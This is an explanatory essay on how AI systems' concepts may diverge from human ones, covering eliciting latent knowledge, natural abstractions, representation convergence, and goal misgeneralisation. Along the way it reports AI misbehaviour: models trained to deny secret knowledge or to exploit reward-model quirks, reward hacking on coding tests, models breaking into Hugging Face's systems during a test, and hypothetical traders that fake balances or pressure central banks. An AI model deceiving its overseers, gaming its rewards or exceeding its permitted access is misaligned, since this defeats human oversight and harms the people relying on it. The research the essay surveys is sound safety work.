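Arbital illustrates the first obstacle with programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei. Their program is meant to make diamonds, and it considers only possible universes made of indivisible atoms. When it finds evidence of quantum physics, its simplest remaining explanation is that a giant computer made of such atoms is simulating everything it sees. It then tries to make diamonds outside the supposed simulation instead of the ones people wanted. The first row of the dollar table describes a similar failure, in which the agent acts only on the remote chance that its old definition still applies.

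A better program would redefine carbon when it learned about nuclei, but it would then have to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, still counts. Yudkowsky's definition includes carbon-14 because it allows any number of neutrons, but he already knew about neutrons when he wrote it. Arbital compares such decisions to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. People who knew all about a chimpanzee's brain would still have to decide how much to care about the animal. The program could ask its programmers, but it would first need to find them in its new model of the world.

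A commenter on the Arbital page argues that the problem arises only because the definition is written by hand. A system that learns from experience how words relate to the world could update that relation when its model of physics changes. Language models support this objection to some extent, because they learn how people use "dollar" without anyone giving them an ontology. A model trained on text about 1971 would probably go on using the word much as people did. The commenter still accepts that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem.

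Money is harder to find in a model of the world than diamond because, as Searle's banknote illustrates, no physical description picks it out. A perfect counterfeit could match a genuine banknote atom for atom and differ only in who printed it. A program that searched a physical model of the world could count the diamonds in a vault, but to count the dollars it would also have to model a central bank and the people who accept its notes. People invent concepts like money for a purpose. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives the example of the pawn in chess, a concept that someone who didn't play games would have no reason to form.

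### Valuing something that may not exist

People want reality to be a certain way, but they can describe what they want only in terms of their own model of the world. Alignment researcher John Wentworth described this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), focusing on *latent variables*, which people infer rather than observe directly. For example, someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants ghosts actually to be happy, and it's unclear what an AI system should do for her if ghosts don't exist.

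Some beliefs about money raise the same problem. Mises Wire's *Today in 1971* (2016), from an institute that campaigns for free markets, notes that Americans had been unable to redeem gold certificates for gold coins since the early 1930s. Suppose an American saver in 1970 treasured her banknotes because she thought the government would exchange them for gold. An assistant that adopted her model of the world would plan on gold she could never collect. If it used its own more accurate model, it would find nothing that matched what she valued, and would have to guess whether she would rather have gold, safety or purchasing power.

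Wentworth also describes an AI system that learns people's preferences by showing them pictures of possible worlds. People rank a world low if the pictures show mass graves, but they don't notice a genocide that never appears in the news. The system may learn that they object to the publicity rather than the killing. An assistant that learns only from its user's reactions to bank statements could likewise come to care about how the statements look.

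Some concepts match patterns that other minds could also find. Trees are similar enough that examining one helps to predict the next, so even an alien might recognise the category. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which Yudkowsky disputes, proposes that the same is true of many other concepts. Payment also follows a repeated pattern, and a system that had to predict what happens in shops would probably need to represent it in some form. It is much less certain that the system would represent a *good use* of money.

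### A true balance and a displayed one

Even if an AI system represents the right fact, people still need a way to extract it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system predicts what a security camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted footage looks best. A plan that replaced the diamond with a convincing fake would look perfect. To predict the footage correctly, the system would have to represent the swap somehow, so the researchers want to train a *reporter*, an extra part of the model that answers questions about what the system represents.

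The same difficulty arises in a hypothetical case where an AI system manages a woman's bank account and predicts what her banking app will display. One plan leaves $2,000 in the account while the app still displays $10,000. She trains a reporter by asking, "Does my account hold $10,000?" in cases where she is sure of the answer.

The training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* finds what the system's model represents about the account and puts it in her terms. A *human simulator* works out what she would believe after looking at the screen.

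| Case | True balance | Displayed balance | Her answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | $10,000 | $10,000 | yes | yes | yes |
| After a large payment | $2,000 | $2,000 | no | no | no |
| Obvious tampering, with an error message on the screen | $2,000 | $10,000 | no | no | no |
| Hidden tampering | $2,000 | $10,000 | not in the training data | no | yes |

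Both reporters match every answer in the first three rows, so they have the same training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Even a million more cases of the same kinds would leave their losses equal. Mistakes in her answers would make training favour the human simulator. If she got three of 1,000 answers wrong because she had overlooked pending payments, a perfect simulator would match all 1,000 and a perfect translator only 997.

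Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to straightforward questions whose answers the system clearly knows. These include what her balance is, even though it exists only as a debt the bank owes her, but not whether the solar shares are a good use of her money. A reliable reporter could therefore reveal a theft without resolving that disagreement.

### Proposed remedies

One kind of remedy is to find training cases in which the two reporters would give different answers. For example, a bank employee could hide money in ways that fool his colleagues, then label those cases himself. A reporter that copied an ordinary observer would get them wrong. But a more thorough simulator that checked for every trick a person might invent would match the employee's labels and still miss a trick that relied on something no human understood.

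AI assistants could help people to understand more, but a system may acquire some kinds of knowledge through ordinary training with far less computation than any research people can follow would need. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that needs little more computation than training the original system, and this approach might need much more. They also consider having people adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions. That model might contain nothing recognisable as an account or a thief, so people could use it to predict what the screen would show but not to label what had happened to the money.

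A second group of remedies leaves the data alone and penalises features that a simulator is likely to have.

| What the penalty targets | Why it might favour the translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary | The dictionary grows with the system's model and could become the more complex of the two |
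| Computation | The translator can look up what the system has already worked out | Simulating a person may be cheap on the training questions, and searching a huge model may be expensive |
| Use of late steps in the prediction | The system works out what happens to the money before it works out the final screen | A thief who first fixes the display settles what the woman will believe before anyone takes the money |
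| Working with many different predictors | A dictionary fits only one system, but a simulator works with any system that predicts the screen | The simulator can learn to give nonsense answers unless it recognises the original system |
| Inconsistent answers | Comparing similar cases can expose a reporter that judges each screen separately | The simulator can learn to keep its answers consistent |

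Christiano and colleagues say their argument against the last remedy is far from conclusive, and they leave open whether a clever choice of data could make the computation penalty work. Their counterexamples are thought experiments, which show that a method could fail but not that it would fail on a real system. In 2021 Christiano estimated a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case was possible. The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, then held a competition for new ideas. In the first round, it evaluated proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to 8 of them.

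### Theory and experiments since 2025

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states part of this argument mathematically. It defines a truthful answer as one that is correct, and an honest answer as the one to which the system assigns the highest probability. If a system assigns a 60% probability to a balance of $2,000 and 40% to $10,000, its honest answer is $2,000, even if the account holds $10,000.

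They prove two results about training by feedback. If the evaluator makes mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally under that feedback simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favour any of the systems that perform optimally in training may still produce one that simulates the evaluator. The second result gives no probability of failure, and it doesn't rule out success when there is a way to select among those systems. Real training methods may favour some of them, for instance the simpler ones, and developers could also select among them by examining a model's internal workings.

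Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the choice between honesty and simulation remains a problem even without an ontology mismatch. They point out that if a system's model had no counterpart to a bank balance, it would be unclear what an honest answer about one would be.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model on oversight of varying quality, then having it answer as if for an ideal evaluator. It cites earlier work that found signals related to truth in models' internal activity, which suggests that models often hold relevant knowledge before they express it reliably. In the bank example, training might include a customer who sees only the app, a clerk who sees the transactions and an auditor who sees the full ledger. The model would have to extrapolate beyond the auditor to an ideal evaluator,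 but it could instead learn to imitate the best auditor in its training data, including what that auditor tends to miss.

Researchers have tested ways to extract knowledge that a model denies having. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use specific knowledge while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers measured how well different techniques helped another language model guess the secret. The most effective technique was to write the opening of an answer and have the trained model continue it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies the same question using censored Chinese models, so the researchers don't have to plant the secret.

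These experiments show that investigators can sometimes find out what a model knows even when it denies knowing it. They deal with an easier case than the one that most worries Christiano and colleagues, in which parts of a system's thinking match no human abstraction. An investigator can guess that a model knows the user is a woman because the investigator already has the concept "woman".

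## Whether AI systems will share human concepts at all

People can ask an AI system about a bank balance only if something in its model of the world corresponds to one. Researchers disagree about how often AI systems will have such counterparts to human concepts, especially systems much more capable than people. Some expect any good learner to arrive at most human concepts, because the structure of the world makes them useful. Others expect an AI's concepts to differ most from human ones on subjects such as effort and value, where a mismatch would do the most harm.

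### Why different minds might agree

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that very different learners would find many of the same concepts. He and David Lorell later made the idea precise with the *natural latent*, a hidden variable that meets two conditions.

Suppose a bent coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time, and someone tosses it in two batches of 100. Call the results *X*₁ and *X*₂, and the coin's bias Λ. The first condition, mediation, is that anyone who knows the bias learns nothing more about one batch from the other:

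*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).

The second condition, redundancy, is that either batch alone shows the bias. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time gives 50 or fewer heads in 100 tosses less than once in 10,000 batches, so a clear majority of heads is enough to identify the bias.

Other descriptions of the coin fail one of these conditions. Nobody can work out the exact number of heads in the first batch from the second. The bias together with the year stamped on the coin meets the first condition, but no number of tosses will reveal the year.

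Suppose a person and an AI system each describe the coin with a natural latent. Either batch alone reveals the system's variable, so that variable must reflect something the two batches share. But once the person's variable is known, the batches have nothing else in common, so her variable must determine the system's. By the same argument, the system's variable determines hers. Each variable can therefore be translated into the other, however differently the two minds work.

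The argument assumes that both learners make the same predictions about the tosses and divide the evidence into the same batches. It also assumes that a natural latent exists and that both learners use it. A coin's bias is an easy case, but the theorem can't establish whether "fairness" or "debt" is another.

### Comparing what networks learn

A related hypothesis can be tested on existing systems. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and text are like two sets of shadows, and a good enough learner might infer the same reality from either.

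Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect different AI models to come to represent the world in similar ways. A model that must do many tasks has fewer workable ways to represent the world than a model that does one. Larger models are better able to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

They also proved a result for an idealised world in which every observation, whether a picture or a sentence, captures an event completely. Certain learners then end up measuring the similarity of two things, *a* and *b*, by

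log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))],

plus a constant. This compares how often the two occur together with how often they would do so by chance. If "rent" and "payday" each appear in 10% of short passages and together in 4%, they occur together four times as often as chance predicts, and the logarithm of 4 is about 1.4. If photographs had the same frequencies, a model trained on photographs would arrive at the same number.

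The proof fails when one kind of data leaves something out. Huh and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that no image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Images also leave out much of what people know about money. A photograph can show a banknote, but not that its owner owes it to someone else.

To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the ten others that a vision model placed closest to it. They then found the ten captions that a language model placed closest to that image's caption, and counted how many of these belonged to the ten images. The overlap was greater for better language models, but the highest score was 0.16 out of 1, or between one and two neighbours in ten. They left open whether this was weak agreement or strong agreement with some noise.

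### What survived later tests

Some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that several common measures give higher scores to wider networks even when their representations are unrelated. Deeper networks also tend to score higher, because researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best match, and having more layers makes a high score by chance more likely.

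The correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer match their images, then recalculate the score many times. The corrected score counts only the similarity above a level that shuffled data rarely reaches. If the raw score is 0.40 and 95% of shuffled scores fall below 0.25, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.20.

After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured by centred kernel alignment, one of the measures used to compare models with people. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 when similarity was measured by nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which things they represent as near one another, but not in how far apart they represent them. They named this weaker claim after Aristotle,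 Plato's student.

Even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, which gave each model much closer neighbours to choose from. The agreement score between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection alone doesn't explain the fall. When the researchers compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten items, agreement between images and text stayed stable.

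In one illustration, a vision model matches a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the photograph's caption with a caption about the same make. Both models recognise cars but organise them differently. Longer captions improved agreement between vision and language models only up to about 100 to 250 words. The newest language models also agreed with vision models less than the original trend predicted from their scores on reasoning tests.

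*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models scored 0.864 for similarity to one another before training, when their internal numbers were still random, and 0.612 afterwards. This suggests that much of the similarity between networks comes from their shared design rather than from learning, although the paper measured similarity with centred kernel alignment, whose raw scores Gröger and colleagues distrust.

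Whether networks are converging therefore depends on what counts as the same representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can judge the Platonic hypothesis until its supporters specify this. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute the conflicting results to different criteria for alignment between representations.

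A matching structure also doesn't establish what it represents. Two networks might both group genuine banknotes with good counterfeits, but that wouldn't show whether their shared category was money or things that look like money. For this kind of reason, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that relying on the hypothesis risks mistaking a spurious correlation for genuine representation.

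These tests mostly compare AI systems with one another, and the systems learned from photographs and sentences that people produced, so the tests can't show what a learner without that material would find. Networks can also agree with one another without agreeing with people. In the listing experiments, models resembled one another much more than they resembled the volunteers. Colour is one of the few cases where Huh and colleagues compared their results with people, and both the models trained on text and the patterns found in images came close to the way people perceive colours.

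### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky expects much less overlap between AI and human concepts. In a 2022 list of reasons why advanced AI could be lethal, he wrote that an AI's thoughts are not built from human concepts and that the AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, suggests that this one belief explains most of the difference between his outlook and Yudkowsky's.

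Yudkowsky's reply in the comments was more moderate than his list. He would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because the concept is useful for predicting the natural world. He expects AI and human concepts to differ more when they are about what one can do with things, and most when they are *reflective*, meaning that their boundaries depend on the mind that uses them.

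Yudkowsky gives the example of the phrase "easy to understand". A person applies it to things she understands with little effort, but she may think of easiness as a property of the things themselves. An AI that has nothing like effort might instead classify problems by which of seven methods solve them. Yudkowsky concedes that the concept of easiness may be general enough to have a counterpart in an AI. He worries more about human values and about corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, both of which he considers heavily reflective.

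Wentworth says that a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable if Yudkowsky were right. A faithful translation of a human concept into the AI's terms might be too long for the system to hold, or so long that training would have to be extremely precise to instil it. The system would then apply an instruction to "keep people safe" to some other category, which could diverge from ours once a powerful system acted on it. Wentworth puts the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point at about 10% to 20%.

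If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, the translation between an AI's concepts and human ones is short, and many approaches to alignment become possible again, though still not easy. In the same exchange, Yudkowsky doubted that current methods could reliably direct an AI towards any intended goal even if its concepts matched ours, and Wentworth agreed that ordinary training would not.

The two positions make different predictions about *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside AI models. If Yudkowsky is right, researchers looking for human concepts in a network will find loose correlations that fail in unfamiliar cases, however good their tools become, and more capable systems will be harder to read. If Wentworth is right, better tools should find short translations that still work in unfamiliar cases. Researchers could test this by measuring how many examples they need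 to locate "electron", "payment" and "easy to understand" in a series of increasingly capable models, and how well each match holds up in new situations. The features that imperfectly tracked human ratings in two Gemma models fall between the two predictions. Those models learned from human writing, so they are a weak test of what an alien learner would do.

### Is money a natural abstraction?

In his 1981 essay *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict everything people do from the movements of particles. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, they predict the exact motions of his fingers as he dials and the vibrations of his vocal cords as he speaks. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways, or a different broker could have placed it, with the same effect on the market. Dennett argued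 that Martians who didn't see this would have missed a real pattern, even though all their predictions were correct.

Dennett's Martians could ignore the pattern because they had unlimited computing power. Real AI systems have limited computing power, so one that had to predict the market would have a strong reason to group together all the ways of buying a share. The thought experiment shows that accurate prediction doesn't logically require human concepts, but it also suggests why a system with limited resources would probably form some of them.

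Money, in the narrow sense of what people accept as payment, comes close to meeting both conditions for a natural latent. An observer who saw thousands of purchases in a town, without knowing which pieces of paper were currency, could work it out from either half of the purchases. Once the observer knew, seeing the baker accept a note would barely help them predict whether the cobbler would accept one.

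The boundary of "money" is less clear. A gift card can be spent only in one shop and a casino chip only in one building, and central banks publish several measures of the money supply because a savings account can be used like cash in some ways but not others. Different learners could easily agree that banknotes are money but disagree about these other cases.

Money need not be reflective in Yudkowsky's sense. A banknote is money only because people accept it, but an AI can treat that acceptance as a fact about its surroundings, like the weather. One reply under Wentworth's post grouped "marriage" with "apple" and "gluon" as a concept that does not depend on the observer. Martin Randall objected in another comment that after a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say the couple had never been married, while Randall would say they had. People disagree similarly about whether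 Bitcoin is money. An AI could still represent each side's usage, because the difference is between the people it observes.

A *good use* of money is a harder concept. For the woman with the leaking roof, it depends on her plans, her fears and how much trouble she is willing to take. A system that relied on its own equivalent of "too much trouble" would misjudge which savings accounts suited her. To avoid this, it would need a detailed model of her mind. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, argued that an AI would predict people better if it represented the values they profess, even those they don't live up to, because people use these values to understand themselves and this affects what they do.

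An AI system can represent a human value without sharing it. A pawnbroker may know what a wedding ring means to the man who pawns it, and use that knowledge to set the interest. An AI could likewise learn that people dread missing a rent payment, and use this only to forecast which tenants will accept an expensive loan. If the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, such a system is more likely to have the concept of hardship, but that gives no reason to think it would want to prevent hardship.

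### Chess concepts that people lacked

An AI system can also have concepts that people don't. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find concepts in AlphaZero that people lacked and teach them to expert players. A version of the study appeared in *PNAS* in 2025.

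The researchers define a concept as a compact unit of knowledge that helps to solve a task and that one player can pass to another. They looked for each concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal activity. For a concept behind a plan, the direction had to be more active along the line of play that AlphaZero preferred than along one it rejected. Among the directions that met this requirement, they chose one that used as few parts of the network as possible.

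The researchers then kept only the concepts that helped another AI player that didn't already have them. From these, they kept only concepts with information found in AlphaZero's games and absent from human ones. Finally, they picked chess positions that illustrated each remaining concept.

In one position, most players would capture on h5 with the rook and continue attacking on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side. According to Schut and colleagues, this is the only plan that keeps its advantage.

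Four leading grandmasters, some of them former world champions, tried to solve such positions, studied AlphaZero's choices and then tried again. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves on the second attempt, and their comments indicated that they understood and appreciated its plans. The players generalised from AlphaZero's examples, so nobody had to put the concepts into words.

Four players are too few to show how large such an improvement usually is, and some of it may have come from getting used to the puzzles. Still, the result shows that people can learn concepts that humans did not already have. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero often combines familiar ideas in ways that go against human chess principles. But because they kept only concepts that another player could learn, their study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge would be hard to teach. In chess, the AI and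 the person also share a board, rules and an aim, whereas a system managing savings might share only the account balance with its user.

### When one side can read the other

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the August meeting of central bankers at Jackson Hole, the economist Brunnermeier (2026) asks what would happen if such a gap appeared in financial markets. He starts by observing that economics usually assumes a common understanding. Two traders may know different facts or expect different things, but when one mentions a rise in interest rates, the other knows what event is meant.

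He defines understanding relative to a question. A person understands a phenomenon if a more detailed correct account of it would not change her answer. Let *a*(*M*, *i*) be the answer that her model *M* gives after some intervention *i*, and let ε be the error she can tolerate. She understands if

‖*a*(*M*, *i*) − *a*(*M*′, *i*)‖ ≤ ε

for every correct refinement *M*′ and every intervention that the question covers.

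For example, someone who thinks shops accept $10 notes because everyone else does can correctly predict that hers will buy lunch tomorrow. Learning how banks settle payments wouldn't change her answer, so she understands money well enough for that question. But a fuller account of money probably would change her answer about what lunch will cost after the central bank doubles the supply of notes, so by this definition she doesn't understand money well enough to answer that.

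Brunnermeier calls understanding *asymmetric* when one party understands how the other will respond to the relevant situations, while the other's best model of the first party is systematically wrong about its responses. A system that is merely hard to explain doesn't meet this definition. An erratic program that nobody can interpret understands nothing itself, and when two trading programs baffle each other, neither understands the other.

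Brunnermeier's main example is the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Commentators at first thought AlphaGo's 37th move was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. Brunnermeier says the asymmetry disappeared once they had worked out the move's logic. The example fits the second half of his definition better than the first, because a system can understand Go without understanding how Lee would respond. However, AlphaGo first learned from human experts' games, which gave it some basis for anticipating people.

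Society already relies on things that few people can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seven decades before scientists learned how it works, and the discovery didn't change how doctors prescribed it. Brunnermeier argues that doctors could trust trials of aspirin because a drug has stable effects and doesn't respond strategically to being tested. An AI agent, however, may adapt its behavior to the test.

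### What a price stops telling people

People can learn from prices only if they know how traders turn news into trades. Suppose everyone knows that traders raise a share price by half the value of any good news they receive. A rise of $3 then indicates news worth $6. If nobody knows the rule, nobody can work out the news from the price, because the same rise could reflect $6 of news, or $1 of news that AI traders amplified threefold by reacting to one another.

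Brunnermeier expects people to trade less in such a market, and to be less willing to buy when prices fall for reasons they can't identify, which would make prices more erratic. Central banks would also lose information, because they study prices to learn what investors know. AI traders could learn a central bank's habits from years of speeches and minutes, then take positions that force it to rescue them.

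He proposes several preparations and acknowledges that most have costs.

| Proposal | Purpose | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A separate market for slow, simple orders | People can go on trading if AI trading malfunctions | Trading is less efficient in normal times |
| Human approval of the largest trades | Someone is liable for them | The person may approve a trade she can't understand |
| Simple, strict rules for central banks | Traders find fewer details to exploit | The rules penalise good risks along with bad ones |
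| AI systems that treat their stated objective as incomplete | They have a reason to defer to people | They must infer what regulators want |

Central banks have traditionally been vague about when they would rescue a bank, so that nobody could count on a rescue. Brunnermeier thinks AI systems would detect any pattern behind the vagueness, and that only genuine randomness within announced limits would still work. The proposal for incomplete objectives has another problem, because a system that inferred a regulator's aims from her past decisions could misread her, as the reward-only observer misread the man who bought the cheap flight.

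Brunnermeier describes his policy analysis as speculative and the scenario as extreme. He thinks the advantages of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks. His argument depends on AI agents having a "radically different representation of the world", which he assumes more than he demonstrates.

Language models are a difficult case for that assumption because they learn from human text. This supports half of his definition, since a model that has read everything a central bank has published may predict the bank well. But it weakens the other half, because a model that learned "inflation" and "default" from economists' writing probably has concepts that economists can at least partly recognise, even if gaps remain in how it uses them.

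A program that learned to trade only from prices and profits, much as AlphaZero learned chess, would be more likely than a language model to develop concepts that nobody can translate. But it would be worse at anticipating the central bank, because it would have no speeches or minutes to learn from. Brunnermeier discusses both kinds of system and cites a 2025 study in which simple reward-driven trading programs coordinated more than language models did.

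He fears a system that reads people well while they systematically misread it, though he gives no example from a real market. Such a system is most plausible as a language model that later receives extensive training on trading profits. It would begin with human concepts, and the later training could add strategies that its written explanations don't describe. Move 37 and the grandmasters' results suggest that people might eventually learn to read such a system. This may be harder in a market than in Go, because a trader can change its strategy as soon as others catch on, while a Go position stays the same as commentators study it.

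## How a conceptual gap turns into unexpected behaviour

An AI system can surprise people even when it uses only familiar concepts. This can happen if its concept matches theirs in every case they have checked but differs in one they haven't. The difference may appear because conditions change, because the system searches so widely that it finds a rare case where the concepts differ, or because it acts on something other than the concept it can put into words.

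### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, deliberately trained the classifier to confuse wolves with snow by choosing 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did.

The researchers wanted to know whether people would notice that the classifier relied on the snow in the pictures. They showed 27 students ten of its answers, eight of them correct, and ten of the students trusted it. After the researchers showed them which parts of each picture had produced the answer, only three did.

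Snow was a *proxy*, a feature that accompanies the intended concept in training but may not later. Sorting the 20 photographs by snow worked as well as sorting them by animal, so the classifier made no mistake by the standard of its training.

### The coin at the end of the level

An agent that learns a proxy will act on it, whereas a classifier only labels things. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

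The agent had lost none of its skill at the game. Langosco and colleagues call it *goal misgeneralisation* when a system remains competent in new conditions but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

Success rates can hide the problem, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, repeated the experiment, and its agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

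It is also hard to tell which proxy an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated the remaining reward. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor walked through the wall in all 114 cases. Apparently the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right.

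In another experiment, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. A person would call this an error if they had pictured the goal as "the line" rather than "the yellow thing".

A third game is closer to the case of money. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and keys were useful only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Most people want money for what it buys, much as the agent needed keys to open chests. A system that learned about money from people who never had enough could likewise keep accumulating it for someone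 who already had plenty.

### Telling a wrong goal from incompetence

Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to tell a misgeneralised goal from plain incompetence. For an observed path *τ*, they calculate

*p*_agent(*τ*) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *R*) *η*(*R*) and *p*_device(*τ*) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *d*) *η*(*d*).

The first sum runs over possible goals *R* and gives the average probability that an agent pursuing such a goal would take the path. The second sum runs over fixed rules of behaviour *d* that have no goal, such as "turn left at every wall". The weights *η* represent how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. If the reward is low and the first sum is larger than the second, the system is probably pursuing the wrong goal.

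On a 20-by-20 grid, this test gave a probability of over 99.9% that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and about 7% for a path that wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting point. But the method needs a list of possible goals, and the researchers concede that the calculation soon becomes impractical for large tasks. It also can't show whether a system that pursues the wrong goal has misunderstood the right one.

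Variety in training makes proxies less likely. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went to the coin wherever it was. But an agent trained to find cheese in a maze kept using the cheese's usual location as a guide until the researchers varied that location over quite a large area.

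### Proxies in language models

Brunnermeier follows earlier researchers in using *outer misalignment* for a training objective that only approximates what people want, and *inner misalignment* for a system that pursues something other than that objective. CoinRun is a case of inner misalignment, since the training objective, getting the coin, was what the developers wanted. With language models, it is often unclear which kind of misalignment has occurred, because the reward usually comes from raters, tests or another model, and each of these only approximates what people want.

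In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a model to seek high scores from reward models. They told it about dozens of invented quirks in how those reward models score answers, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit most of them. The model also exploited quirks it had not been trained to exploit, so it had learned something more general than the individual quirks. This shows that a language model can acquire a proxy of this kind, but not that ordinary training produces one.

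Another experiment relied more on ordinary training. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. When an instruction during training described the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated almost every time, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The reward was the same in both versions, so what a model learns from an action seems to depend partly on whether the action counts as cheating or as following instructions.

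Outside such experiments, the evidence is harder to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Brunnermeier, citing OpenAI, says they were looking for the test's solutions. METR, a research organisation that investigated the incident, concluded in August that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. In either account, the models seem to have pursued the score instead of the skill it was supposed to measure. But the developers had weakened the models' tendency to refuse such work, and we can't tell from this incident alone which goal training had produced.

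### A bond trader that learned the wrong lesson

In Brunnermeier's hypothetical example of a proxy, developers train a trading system to earn the best return for the risk, using data from decades in which interest rates fell. Holding long-term bonds was a good way to do that throughout the period, so the system may learn holding them as its goal. When rates begin to rise, it still pursues that goal competently.

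Bond prices move in the opposite direction to interest rates, because a bond's fixed payments are worth more when new bonds pay less. *Duration* measures how strongly the price reacts:

percentage change in price ≈ −duration × change in rates in percentage points.

A bond with a duration of 15 years gains about 15% in price if its yield falls by one percentage point, and loses about 15% if its yield rises by one point. These figures are approximate. For a bond that makes a single payment in 15 years, with interest compounded continuously, the gain is 16% and the loss is 14%.

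As long as interest rates fall, "hold long bonds" and "earn good returns for the risk" lead to the same trades, so past profits can't show which goal a system has learned. Suppose rates then rise by one point a year for three years. A system that kept its duration at 15 would turn $10,000 into about $6,400, not counting interest. A system that had learned the intended goal could have moved into short-term bonds and lost much less.

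The losses alone would not prove that the system had the wrong goal. It might aim for good returns but have a false belief that rates will fall. Its developers could ask it to forecast rates and the resulting bond prices. If it correctly predicted the loss and bought long bonds anyway, a learned proxy would be the more likely explanation.

Adding a period of rising rates to the training data might help, as moving the coin in 2% of levels did. But the maze with the cheese suggests that a few years of rising rates may not be enough.

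### A search that finds the exceptions

The trading system fails when conditions change. A powerful search can cause a similar failure under unchanged conditions, even when the person's concept and the system's agree on nearly every case.

In an invented example, an assistant looks for a savings product for the woman with the leaking roof. It judges return by what the provider advertises, while she means the money she will get back. The two figures are the same for 999 out of 1,000 products, but the remaining one is a fraud that advertises a very high return and pays nothing.

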